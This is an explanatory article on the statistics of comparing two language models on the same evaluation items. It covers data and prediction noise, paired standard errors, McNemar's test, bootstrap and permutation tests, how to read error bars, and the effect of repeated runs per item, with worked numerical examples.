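# Comparing language models on the same prompts: paired and counterbalanced designs and their error bars

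## What an error bar on a model comparison means

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. To compare two models on some kind of work, researchers give both the same evaluation, which is a set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Each prompt and its scoring rule form an *item*. The rule might use an answer key, a test that runs the code a model wrote, or a judge (a person or another language model) to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Each model's score is its average over the items, and researchers usually compare the models by the difference between their scores.

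Some of the gap between two models' scores is luck, and an error bar shows how much luck to allow for. Its width depends on the number of items, whether both models answered the same items, how many times each model answered them, whether the items come in related groups, and whether a judge saw the two answers in both orders. A calculation that ignores these details can give an error bar that is wrong by a factor of two or more.

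### An evaluation as an experiment

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats evaluation scores as the results of an experiment, though they are often reported as plain facts, such as 65.5% for model A and 63.0% for model B. Miller assumes that the items are a random draw from a "super-population", a much larger, unseen collection of items that could equally well have been in the evaluation. We want to know the model's average over that whole collection, and its average over the items in the evaluation is an estimate of it.

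Miller splits the score on item $i$ into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the average the model would reach on that item over endless attempts, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of this one attempt. So chance gets in at two points. Another draw of items would have brought easier or harder ones; this is *data noise*. And the same model might have answered the same item differently on another run, which is *prediction noise*. (The names are those of Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.)

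Data noise is easy to forget because rerunning the evaluation on the same questions never reveals it. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model repeats its own answers on every run, yet B is still not reliably better. If A has an even chance of getting a newly drawn question right, its score on 100 such questions typically differs from 50 by about 5, so a gap of 2 is routine.

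### The statistical terms, with numbers

Suppose two models answer the same ten items and each gets five right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, both models average 0.5. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from their average. Every score is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.25. The *standard deviation* is its square root, 0.5. For right-or-wrong scores with average $p$, the variance is always $p(1-p)$.

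*Covariance* measures whether the two models' scores move together. For each item, we subtract each model's average from its score and multiply the two differences. The covariance is the average of these products. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, and both models are right on four items, both are wrong on four, and each alone is right on one of the remaining two, the products are +0.25 eight times and −0.25 twice, so the covariance is 0.15. *Correlation* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. Both standard deviations here are 0.5, so the correlation is 0.15/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

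The *standard error* is the standard deviation an estimate would have if someone repeated the whole evaluation with fresh random draws. It follows from the variance in two steps. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total of $n$ independent scores has $n$ times the variance of one score. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$. What remains is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}}, \qquad \text{or, for right-or-wrong scores,} \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

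With 100 items and a score of 50%, this comes to 5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many items. The second form applies only when each item is scored 0 or 1. Using it when answers can earn partial credit tends to make the error bar too wide, a mistake Miller finds in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models.

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, so from 40.2% to 59.8% in this example. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which approximates the distribution of an average of many independent scores but can be badly wrong when there are few items. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, 95% is how often such intervals would contain the true value over many studies, provided every assumption behind them held; any one interval either contains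 it or does not.

Now the gap. If A and B each answered their own independent draw of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

The variances add although the calculation subtracts one score from the other, because a lucky draw for A does nothing to offset a lucky draw for B. With equal standard errors, the gap has $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times the standard error of either model. (When both models answer the same items, a covariance term enters and usually makes the result smaller.)

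Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When accuracy is near 50%, one model's standard error is about 4 points. If an analyst treats two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is about 5.5 points, so the gap must be at least about 11 points to be significant.

"Significant" refers to the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal and all the other assumptions held. A 5-point gap on HumanEval gives p = 0.37 by this formula, so equal models would show a gap at least that large 37% of the time. This does not mean there is a 37% probability that the models are equal, because the calculation assumes they are.

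Analysts conventionally call a gap significant when p is 0.05 or less. This sets the *false-positive rate*, the share of comparisons between truly equal models that come out significant, at 5%. It does not mean that 5% of significant findings are false, a misreading that Greenland and colleagues also warn against. *Power* is the probability that a real gap of a given size comes out significant. On HumanEval, this test has a power of about 15% for a true gap of 5 points and about 50% for a true gap of 11 points.

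*evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for this kind of analysis, warns that even on a few thousand items, a 2-point gap is frequently within the noise. With 2,000 items and scores near 70%, the independent formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the gap, so a 2-point gap has a p-value of 0.17.

### What the bar is supposed to cover

The definition of a standard error refers to repeating the evaluation with fresh draws, but the formula doesn't specify what is redrawn. That choice determines which sources of variation the standard error includes.

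If the claim concerns these exact items, a repeat would reuse them, and only prediction noise counts. If it concerns all similar items, a repeat would bring new ones, and both kinds of noise count. With one answer per item their variances add:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

An even broader claim also covers other judges and other wordings of the prompt. Variation from those choices adds to the uncertainty, and using more items does not reduce this variation, as Messing (2026) shows by simulation in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*.

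Two extreme cases show the difference between the first two targets. One model always solves the same 50 of 100 items and always fails the other 50. Another has an even chance of solving each item on every attempt. If each scores 50%, the formula gives both a standard error of 5 points, which is correct for the population of similar items. For these exact 100 items, 5 points is still correct for the second model, but the first model's standard error is zero because every repeat would give 50%.

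Real models fall in between, often nearer the first case. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *New Report*, its February 2026 announcement of publication AI 800-3. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, the simple interval was much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the answer to whether one model is better than another can depend on the target, even on the same data.

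Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode. They found that treating a model's 495 answers as independent items gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because five attempts at one problem carry much less information than attempts at five different problems. For the 99 problems themselves, the same interval was about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as random variation between runs.

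### Fixed items or a sample of items

The first argument for treating the items as fixed is that benchmark builders rarely draw them at random. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers by 29 experts, found random sampling in 17.1% of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets, and a further 27.0% did so partly. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems on the site, and concede that treating these as a sample from a wider population is an idealisation.

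In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) made a general objection in the context of criminal-justice research. They argue that if a population is defined only as whatever the data might have been a random sample of, both the population and inferences to it are imaginary. One alternative is to treat the data in hand as the entire population. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers this appropriate for some uses with language models, such as reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Repeating the evaluation would use those same problems, so the spread in their difficulty is not sampling noise.

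Treating the items as the whole population severely limits what one can conclude, though, as Berk and Freedman acknowledge. In their example, a survey of the women living in one shelter, treated as a whole population, can guide plans for those residents but supports no inference about future residents or any other shelter. People who quote benchmark scores usually want to conclude more than that. Wang accepts fixed items in two situations. One is a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, where the goal is to know those questions. The other is an important open problem such as P versus NP, where the goal is to solve that problem. In other cases, Wang argues, people care about the ability behind the score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, explains that the practical benefit of treating questions as a sample is that the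 original conclusion should generally hold if someone wrote a new evaluation with the same mix of difficulty. Even Ye, whose method targets fixed benchmarks, holds that some questions concern the wider population, such as whether a training technique narrows what models can solve.

In most cases, the wording of the claim determines which noise the error bar should include. For "B outscored A on HumanEval", it should include only prediction noise, but for "B is better at programming", it should include data noise too, even if the items weren't drawn at random. A standard error doesn't account for bias in how the items were selected, so the broader claim is already less certain than the error bar suggests, and leaving out data noise would understate the uncertainty further.

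### Reading bars on a chart

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their error bars overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the models are equal. In an invented example from Miller's paper, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. Their separate 95% intervals, 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly. But the 2.5-point gap has a standard error of 0.96 points, which gives p = 0.009 even with the formula that treats the two scores as independent. Checking for overlap by eye amounts to adding the two standard errors, while the formula takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller.

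The overlap can be larger when the bars differ in length. Greenland and colleagues give the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the difference has p = 0.03. However, if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level under the same assumptions.

Many charts don't show 95% intervals at all. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts from AI developers and found that nearly all the error bars extended one standard error each way, most of them without a clear label. The only report Arawjo came across with 95% intervals was from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A bar of one standard error contains the true value about 68% of the time, so it is roughly half as long as the interval many viewers take it for. For two independent scores with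 equal standard errors, the bars relate to the p-value like this:

| Gap, in standard errors of one model | p-value | Bars of one standard error | 95% bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.16 | just touch | overlap |
| 2.8 | 0.05 | clear of each other | overlap |
| 3.9 | 0.006 | clear of each other | just touch |

Between the first two rows, short error bars do not overlap even though the difference is not significant. Between the last two, the difference is significant even though 95% bars overlap.

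Research experience does little to prevent people from misreading error bars. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 published researchers adjusted a figure until two averages looked just significantly different, and many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In one of those studies, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about a confidence interval were all false, and the more experienced participants did no better. When a chart is mainly meant to show the difference between two averages, *Confidence intervals for two sample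 means* suggests the simple alternative of plotting that difference with its own interval.

### Bars that are too narrow and bars that are too wide

An error bar that is too narrow overstates significance. If the standard error for a gap is half what it should be, the nominal 95% interval contains the true gap only about 67% of the time, and two equal models appear significantly different in about 33% of comparisons instead of 5%. Treating related items as independent can make the standard error too small.

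An error bar that is too wide understates the significance of a difference. If the standard error is twice what it should be, false positives almost disappear, but a gap that a correct analysis would detect 80% of the time reaches significance only 13% of the time. The usual cause is applying the formula for independent samples to two models that answered the same items.

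## Scoring both models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same items, a hard set tends to lower both scores and an easy set tends to raise both. Subtracting one score from the other cancels much of this effect. Wang compares this to exams. If A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's, B may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the 10-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that B is better. A *paired* analysis takes advantage of this by using the difference between the two models' scores on each item.

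### The variance of a paired difference

For each item, the *paired difference* is A's score minus B's score. The average of these differences equals the difference between the models' average scores, so pairing affects only the standard error of that difference. The paired differences are a single list of $n$ numbers, so the usual formula for the standard error of an average applies.

To compare the result with the unpaired formula, let $a_i$ be the distance of A's score on item $i$ from A's average, and $b_i$ the same for B. The paired difference on that item is then $a_i - b_i$ away from its own average, and its square is

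$$(a_i - b_i)^2 = a_i^2 + b_i^2 - 2a_ib_i$$

Averaging over all items turns the two squares into variances and the product into a covariance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}}$$

The unpaired formula omits the covariance term, so its error bar is too wide whenever the covariance is positive. In the earlier example of two models and ten items, the variance of the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.20, but the unpaired formula uses 0.50.

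If the two models' scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the unpaired variance is $1/(1-\rho)$ times the paired variance. In the ten-item example, the correlation is 0.6, so the factor is 2.5. An unpaired comparison would need 2.5 times as many items to reach the same standard error, because the number of items needed is proportional to the variance. With the same number of items, its error bar would be about 1.6 times as wide, because the width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

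Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, but makes an arithmetic slip. The paper says pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. In fact each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, which leaves 1/12, a cut of one half. (Miller's sample-size example uses the wrong figure too.)

### Why the covariance is usually positive

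The randomness in A's answer to an item is independent of the randomness in B's, so prediction noise adds nothing to the covariance. All of the covariance comes from the models' long-run average scores on each item, and it is positive if the two models tend to score high and low on the same items. For example, almost any model scores lower on an item that needs a long calculation, and nearly all models are marked wrong on an item with a wrong answer key.

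Wang charted the results of many models item by item and found that models with similar overall accuracy also did similarly on individual items. Wang suggests this is because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between the right-or-wrong scores of four models on multiple-choice questions. At those correlations, the unpaired formula overstates the variance of the difference between two models' scores by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.1.

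Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. The paired formula doesn't use this agreement rate, since two wrong answers count the same whether or not they match, but the rate suggests that different models often fail for the same reasons.

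### Right-or-wrong scores and McNemar's test

When each score is 1 or 0, the paired difference is +1 if only A solves the item, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. Items with a nonzero difference are *discordant*. Let $b$ be the number of items that only A solves and $c$ the number that only B solves.

The gap between the models is $(b-c)/n$. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant item and 0 on every other, so its average is $(b+c)/n$. A variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

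$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2$$

Now suppose the models are equally good. Each discordant item is then like a fair coin toss, as likely to favour A as B. The expected gap is zero, the second term disappears, and the standard error of $b-c$ is $\sqrt{b+c}$. Dividing one by the other gives the test statistic:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the square of this quantity in 1947 as a test for comparing two percentages from samples that are not independent. An exact version of *McNemar's test* does not need the bell curve. It calculates the probability that $b+c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as $b$ and $c$ did.

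### A worked example with 1,000 items

In this invented example, models A and B answer the same 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 690 | 90 | 780 |
| A wrong | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

A scores 78% and B scores 75%, a gap of 3 points. The variances are 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716 for A and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for B. Without the covariance, the standard error is

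$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1716 + 0.1875}{1000}} = 0.0190$$

or 1.90 points. The gap is 1.58 standard errors, with p = 0.11 and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 6.7 points. On this calculation, the two models might well be equal.

For right-or-wrong scores, the covariance is the share of items that both models solve minus the product of their accuracies: 0.690 − 0.78 × 0.75 = 0.105. Including it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1716 + 0.1875 - 2 \times 0.105}{1000}} = 0.0122$$

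or 1.22 points. The gap is now 2.46 standard errors, with p = 0.014 and an interval from 0.6 to 5.4 points. The discordant counts lead to the same standard error, because 150/1,000 − (30/1,000)² = 0.1491, which is also what remains after subtracting the covariance term.

McNemar's test gives $z = 30/\sqrt{150} = 2.45$ and again p = 0.014. The z is slightly below 2.46 because McNemar's test computes the variance as if the models were equal. The exact version gives p = 0.018.

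The two accuracies alone cannot reveal the paired standard error. Models that score 78% and 75% could overlap in many ways, and the extremes are far apart:

| Both right | Only A | Only B | Neither | Correlation | Paired standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 30 | 0 | 220 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 5.56 |
| 690 | 90 | 60 | 160 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 2.46 |
| 585 | 195 | 165 | 55 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
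| 530 | 250 | 220 | 0 | −0.31 | 2.17 | 1.39 |

The 850 items on which the models agree have almost no influence on the test. If the evaluation had another 9,000 items that both models solved, the gap would shrink from 3 points to 0.3, but its standard error would shrink by the same factor and $z$ would still be 2.45. The p-value therefore doesn't show how large the gap is, so the two should be reported together.

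*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) checks for damage from compression with a one-sided version of the exact test, which looks only for a decline. The paper reports running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 25,282 items, then again with part of its computation at lower numerical precision. The original alone solved 1,241 items and the compressed version alone solved 1,042, so accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. By the unpaired formula, this drop is 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, which makes the drop more than four standard errors, and the exact test gave p = 0.00002.

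A large number of discordant items isn't by itself evidence that one model is better. Another compressed version in the same study differed from the original on 2,201 items, almost as many as the 2,283 in the first case. But 1,095 favoured the original and 1,106 the compressed version, so there was no sign that compression had made the model worse. Even rerunning the unmodified model changed the result on 331 items, because small rounding errors can alter an answer.

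Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items whose results are unlikely to change, since items on which the models agree add work but almost no information to the test. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and found 5,604 that it either always solved or always failed. Dropping these removed nearly half of the work but kept 86% to 89% of the discordant items in two later comparisons. The accuracy gap is larger on a reduced set like this than on the full benchmark, so it shouldn't replace the benchmark score.

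### Choosing a paired test

McNemar's test needs only two counts, but it works only for right-or-wrong scores. Three other tests work for graded scores, such as a mark out of ten or the share of checks a program passes.

| Test | When to use it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Right-or-wrong scores | The two discordant counts | p-value |
| Paired t-test | Average of graded scores, many items | One difference per item | p-value and interval |
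| Paired bootstrap | Any summary of the scores, including ones that are not averages | Both models' results on every item | Standard error and interval |
| Permutation test | Graded scores, especially with an irregular distribution | One difference per item | p-value |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error and compares the result with a slightly wider version of the bell curve. With hundreds of items the two curves are practically the same. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, uses McNemar's test to compare how often two models correctly identify a word's dictionary form, and the paired t-test to compare their numerical translation scores for each sentence.

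The paired bootstrap simulates drawing a new set of items. A program picks $n$ items at random from the evaluation, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the models' scores. After thousands of repeats, the standard deviation of the gaps estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of the gaps form an interval. Both models' scores on each item must stay together, since resampling the two models separately gives the unpaired error. Wang compares the two methods on two training runs of a model tested on 500 software problems. The runs showed no meaningful difference under the unpaired bootstrap, but the gap was 1.7 standard errors under the paired bootstrap.

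Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, where a formula is enough. It is more useful for other statistics, such as rank correlations. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) used the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes to measure how well models and people ranked the prospects of 30 business projects. To compare two forecasters, the study resampled the projects 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the forecasters' correlations each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation was 0.03 higher than GPT-5's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.69).

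A permutation test assumes that the two models are interchangeable on every item. Swapping their names on an item reverses the sign of that item's difference, so under this assumption either sign was equally likely. The test reverses signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. With right-or-wrong scores, this amounts to the exact McNemar test.

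*Autorubric* (2026), a paper on grading open-ended answers, compares two AI research assistants, one from Google and one from OpenAI, on the same 65 questions. The confidence intervals for the two assistants' scores overlapped, but a permutation test on the 65 score differences gave p = 0.003 for Google's lead. When a different judge model graded the answers, the lead was about half as large and no longer significant (p = 0.22).

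Graded scores can be converted to right-or-wrong ones so that McNemar's test applies. Kübler and colleagues tried this, and also tried counting only which model scored higher on each item. Both methods discard useful information, and a permutation test on the full scores detected damage better.

For right-or-wrong scores, the choice among paired tests makes little difference unless a result is borderline. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated five tests, including four versions of McNemar's test, on sets of 500 items. All five had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. For a gap that they should detect 80% of the time, their median power was between 76% and 79%. In one real comparison, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 items. The basic McNemar test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054, so the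 result is weak evidence whichever test is used.

### How much pairing gains

Kotawala also measured the gain from pairing on real results from five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing all ten pairs of models on four benchmarks gave 40 comparisons. For the median comparison, the unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. This factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, with the middle half of the comparisons between 1.60 and 2.75. It was always close to $1/(1-\rho)$, as the algebra predicts. The unpaired error bar was about 1.5 times too wide for the median comparison.

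Miller's sample-size formula is paired. Miller introduces it with the words "We assume a paired analysis", and it contains the same covariance term as the paired variance. Kotawala mistakenly calls the formula unpaired and describes the factor of 2.15 as a comparison with it. The factor correctly measures what pairing gains over an unpaired calculation, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in Miller's formula.

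Wang looked at a much larger collection of comparisons, more than 100,000 pairs of models across many evaluations, and proposes a rule of thumb:

$$SE(A-B) \approx SE(A)$$

The paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The unpaired formula would make it 1.4 times as large. This rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 and a saving of about half the items, close to Kotawala's median. On HumanEval, pairing lowers the gap needed for significance from about 11 points to 8. In the 1,000-item example, A's standard error is 1.31 points and the paired standard error is 1.22.

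Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty. Suppose that both models have the same chance $u$ of solving a given item, and that $u$ is near 0 or 1 for most items. If each model answers once, they disagree on that item with probability $2u(1-u)$. Wang finds that a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the models' overall accuracy, fits the spread of $u$ well. The average rate of disagreement is then exactly $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of one model's scores, so the two standard errors match.

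The rule is less reliable for closely related models. For Kübler and colleagues' compressed Llama model, it predicts a standard error of 0.31 points, but the true figure was 0.19. Compressed models typically disagree with the original on about 10% of items, and Kübler and colleagues estimate that the unpaired error bar is then about 2.2 times too wide. Wang's measurements cover only right-or-wrong scores and pairs of models with fairly similar accuracy, so it's unclear how well the rule holds for graded answers.

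### When pairing helps little

Pairing reduces noise less when the models often guess, because a lucky guess by one model doesn't help predict whether the other will answer correctly. Wang found that on multiple-choice evaluations, comparisons between models scoring close to chance were almost as noisy as if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small models on 1,497 difficult multiple-choice questions as an example. The models scored between 24% and 29%. Pairing lowered the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from about 1.6 points to between 1.1 and 1.4, which implies that their scores on individual questions were correlated at only about 0.26 to 0.50. The highest correlation was between a model and its chat version. The same 5 of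 the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing.

But that count understates the gain. For one pair with a 2.5-point gap, pairing lowered the p-value from 0.13 to 0.051, just above the significance threshold. In a single test of whether all six models were equal, accounting for which question each score belonged to lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.0005.

If two models' scores are uncorrelated, the paired and unpaired standard errors are the same. If the correlation is negative, the paired one is larger. For example, suppose an evaluation is half law and half medicine. Model A solves 90% of the law items and 50% of the medical ones, and model B does the reverse, so both average 70%. If their results are independent within each subject, the correlation is −0.19 and the paired standard error is 9% larger than the unpaired one. An analyst should still use the paired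 figure, because the unpaired error bar is too narrow. Pairing gives the right standard error for shared items whatever the correlation, so analysts shouldn't calculate both and report the smaller.

### Different prompts and different software

An item includes its prompt and scoring rule, so two models have not answered the same item if only one saw worked examples in the prompt. The same applies if their results come from different *harnesses*, the programs that send prompts to a model, extract its answers and score them. The questions may still be equally hard for both models, and pairing may still narrow the error bar. But any advantage one model gets from its prompt or harness is included in the gap between their scores, and no standard error accounts for it.

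Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, and the paired test gave a p-value of practically zero. When they spot-checked the compressed model with different software, the loss was much less severe, which suggested a bug in the software they had first used to run it. The difference in scores was real, but the test could not show whether the model or the software had caused it.

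Such problems can be hard to see in published tables. *evalci* reanalyses a table of nine models from Meta's Llama 3 report and notes that the table doesn't show whether all the scores came from one harness or some came from the other companies' reports.

### When item-level results are missing

Every paired test requires both models' results on each item, or at least how often those results differed. Evaluation software records this, but researchers often publish only the averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing the full records should become a norm, because developers routinely discard them once they have the overall scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, had to use average scores because many of the benchmarks had no item-level results available.

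An analyst who has only the averages can use the unpaired formula, as *evalci* does for the nine models. This is cautious as long as the two models' scores are positively correlated. Any gap that is significant under the unpaired formula would then also be significant in a paired analysis. Some gaps that miss the threshold under the unpaired formula might also be significant in a paired analysis.

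A published correlation is enough to do better. Miller gives the formula for recovering the paired standard error from the two models' own standard errors and the correlation $r$ between their item scores:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

In the 1,000-item example, the separate standard errors are 1.31 and 1.37 points and the correlation is 0.585, which again gives a paired standard error of 1.22 points. Accounting for the correlation can matter a good deal even when the gap is already significant. In Miller's example with 5,000 mathematics problems, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 0.96 points to 0.68 and the p-value from 0.009 to 0.0002. Miller recommends that reports comparing two or more models include the differences, their paired standard errors and the correlations.

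For right-or-wrong scores, the share of items on which the models agree can replace the correlation in calculating the variance of the paired difference. If two models agree on 85% of items and their accuracies differ by 3 points, the variance is 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.1491, as before.

If a report gives neither figure, an analyst can work out the smallest correlation that would make the gap significant. For the 3-point gap in the example, it is about 0.35. The correlations in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* are higher than that, but several pairs in Mandujano Reyes's data fall below it, so the gap is probably but not certainly significant. A correlation borrowed from other data should come from similar models on a similar evaluation, with the same number of answers per item, because averaging several answers reduces random variation and raises the correlation.

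## Asking each model the same question several times

Running each item several times and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so repeating helps more when prediction noise makes up a larger share of the variance. That share is often very different for one model's score than for the gap between two models.

### Splitting one model's variance

As before, let $x_i$ be a model's long-run average score on item $i$. The data variance, $D$, is the variance of $x_i$ across items. The prediction variance, $P$, is the run-to-run variance of the score on a single item, averaged over all items. By the *law of total variance*, the variance of one answer to one randomly drawn item is their sum:

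$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = D + P$$

For right-or-wrong scores, $x_i$ is the probability that the model solves item $i$, and the run-to-run variance on that item is $x_i(1-x_i)$, or $x_i - x_i^2$. If the overall accuracy is $p$, then $P$ is $p$ minus the average of $x_i^2$, and $D$ is the average of $x_i^2$ minus $p^2$. Their sum is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$, which is the usual variance of a right-or-wrong score and confirms the law in this case.

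Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each item in half of an evaluation and a 10% chance in the other half. Its accuracy is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. Every $x_i$ is 0.4 from the average, so $D$ is 0.16. The remaining 0.09 is $P$, which is 0.9 × 0.1 on every item.

If the model answers each of $n$ items $K$ times and we average the $K$ scores on each item, the prediction part falls to $P/K$, because the runs are independent. More runs don't make the items any more representative, so $D$ stays the same:

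$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{D + P/K}{n}}$$

Miller works through a case in which items range evenly from impossible ($x_i = 0$) to certain ($x_i = 1$). Here $D$ is 1/12 and $P$ is 1/6, so with $K$ answers per item the variance is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ times the variance with one answer. Two answers cut it by 1/3, four by 1/2 and six by 5/9. The reduction can't exceed 2/3, because $D$ is a third of the one-answer variance. Miller advises raising $K$ until $P/K$ is much smaller than $D$.

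Some evaluations can get the same benefit without repeated runs. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, the probability of the correct token can serve as the score. This removes $P$, so a single run achieves the full 2/3 reduction in Miller's example. The method doesn't work if the model reasons in writing first, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

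### Splitting the variance of a gap

For a paired difference, the data variance is the variance across items of $x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}$, the gap between the two models' long-run averages. Call it $d$. The two models' random variation is independent, so their prediction variances add. With $K$ answers per item from each model,

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d + (P_A + P_B)/K}{n}}$$

Pairing usually makes $d$ small, but only averaging reduces the prediction noise, $P_A$ and $P_B$. Prediction noise is therefore often most of the noise left after pairing.

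Miller's example can be extended to show this. Suppose two models both have items spread evenly from impossible to certain, and their long-run averages have a correlation of 0.9. Then $d$ is 2 × (1/12) × (1 − 0.9), or 1/60, while the two prediction variances add up to 1/3. The table gives the variance per item, before dividing by $n$:

| Answers per item | One model's score | Reduction | Paired difference | Reduction |
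|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | – | 0.350 | – |
| 2 | 0.167 | 33% | 0.183 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 50% | 0.100 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.111 | 56% | 0.072 | 79% |
| No limit | 0.083 | 67% | 0.017 | 95% |

With one answer per item, the correlation between the two models' scores is only 0.3, although their long-run averages have a correlation of 0.9. Random variation hides most of the similarity, so an analyst who saw the 0.3 might wrongly conclude that the models have little in common and that pairing is hardly worthwhile.

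The table also shows that comparing two models can justify more repeats than scoring one. Under Miller's rule, $K$ should be well above 2 for a single model here, but well above 20 for the paired difference.

### Pooling all the answers

With $K$ answers to each of $n$ items, putting $nK$ into the standard error formula is wrong because it treats every answer as if it came from a separate item. It divides the data variance by $K$ as well, although there are still only $n$ items. In Miller's example with ten answers per item, the pooled formula gives a variance of 0.025/$n$ when the true figure is 0.100/$n$, so the error bar is half as wide as it should be. The error bar was too narrow by about the same factor in Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode results, which used five attempts per problem.

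The mistake matters less when prediction noise dominates. For the paired difference in the table, pooling ten answers per item makes the error bar only 16% too narrow. But the correct calculation is just as easy. The analyst averages each item's $K$ scores, then treats the $n$ averages as the data. Their variance across items already includes both $D$ and $P/K$, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the two parts separately.

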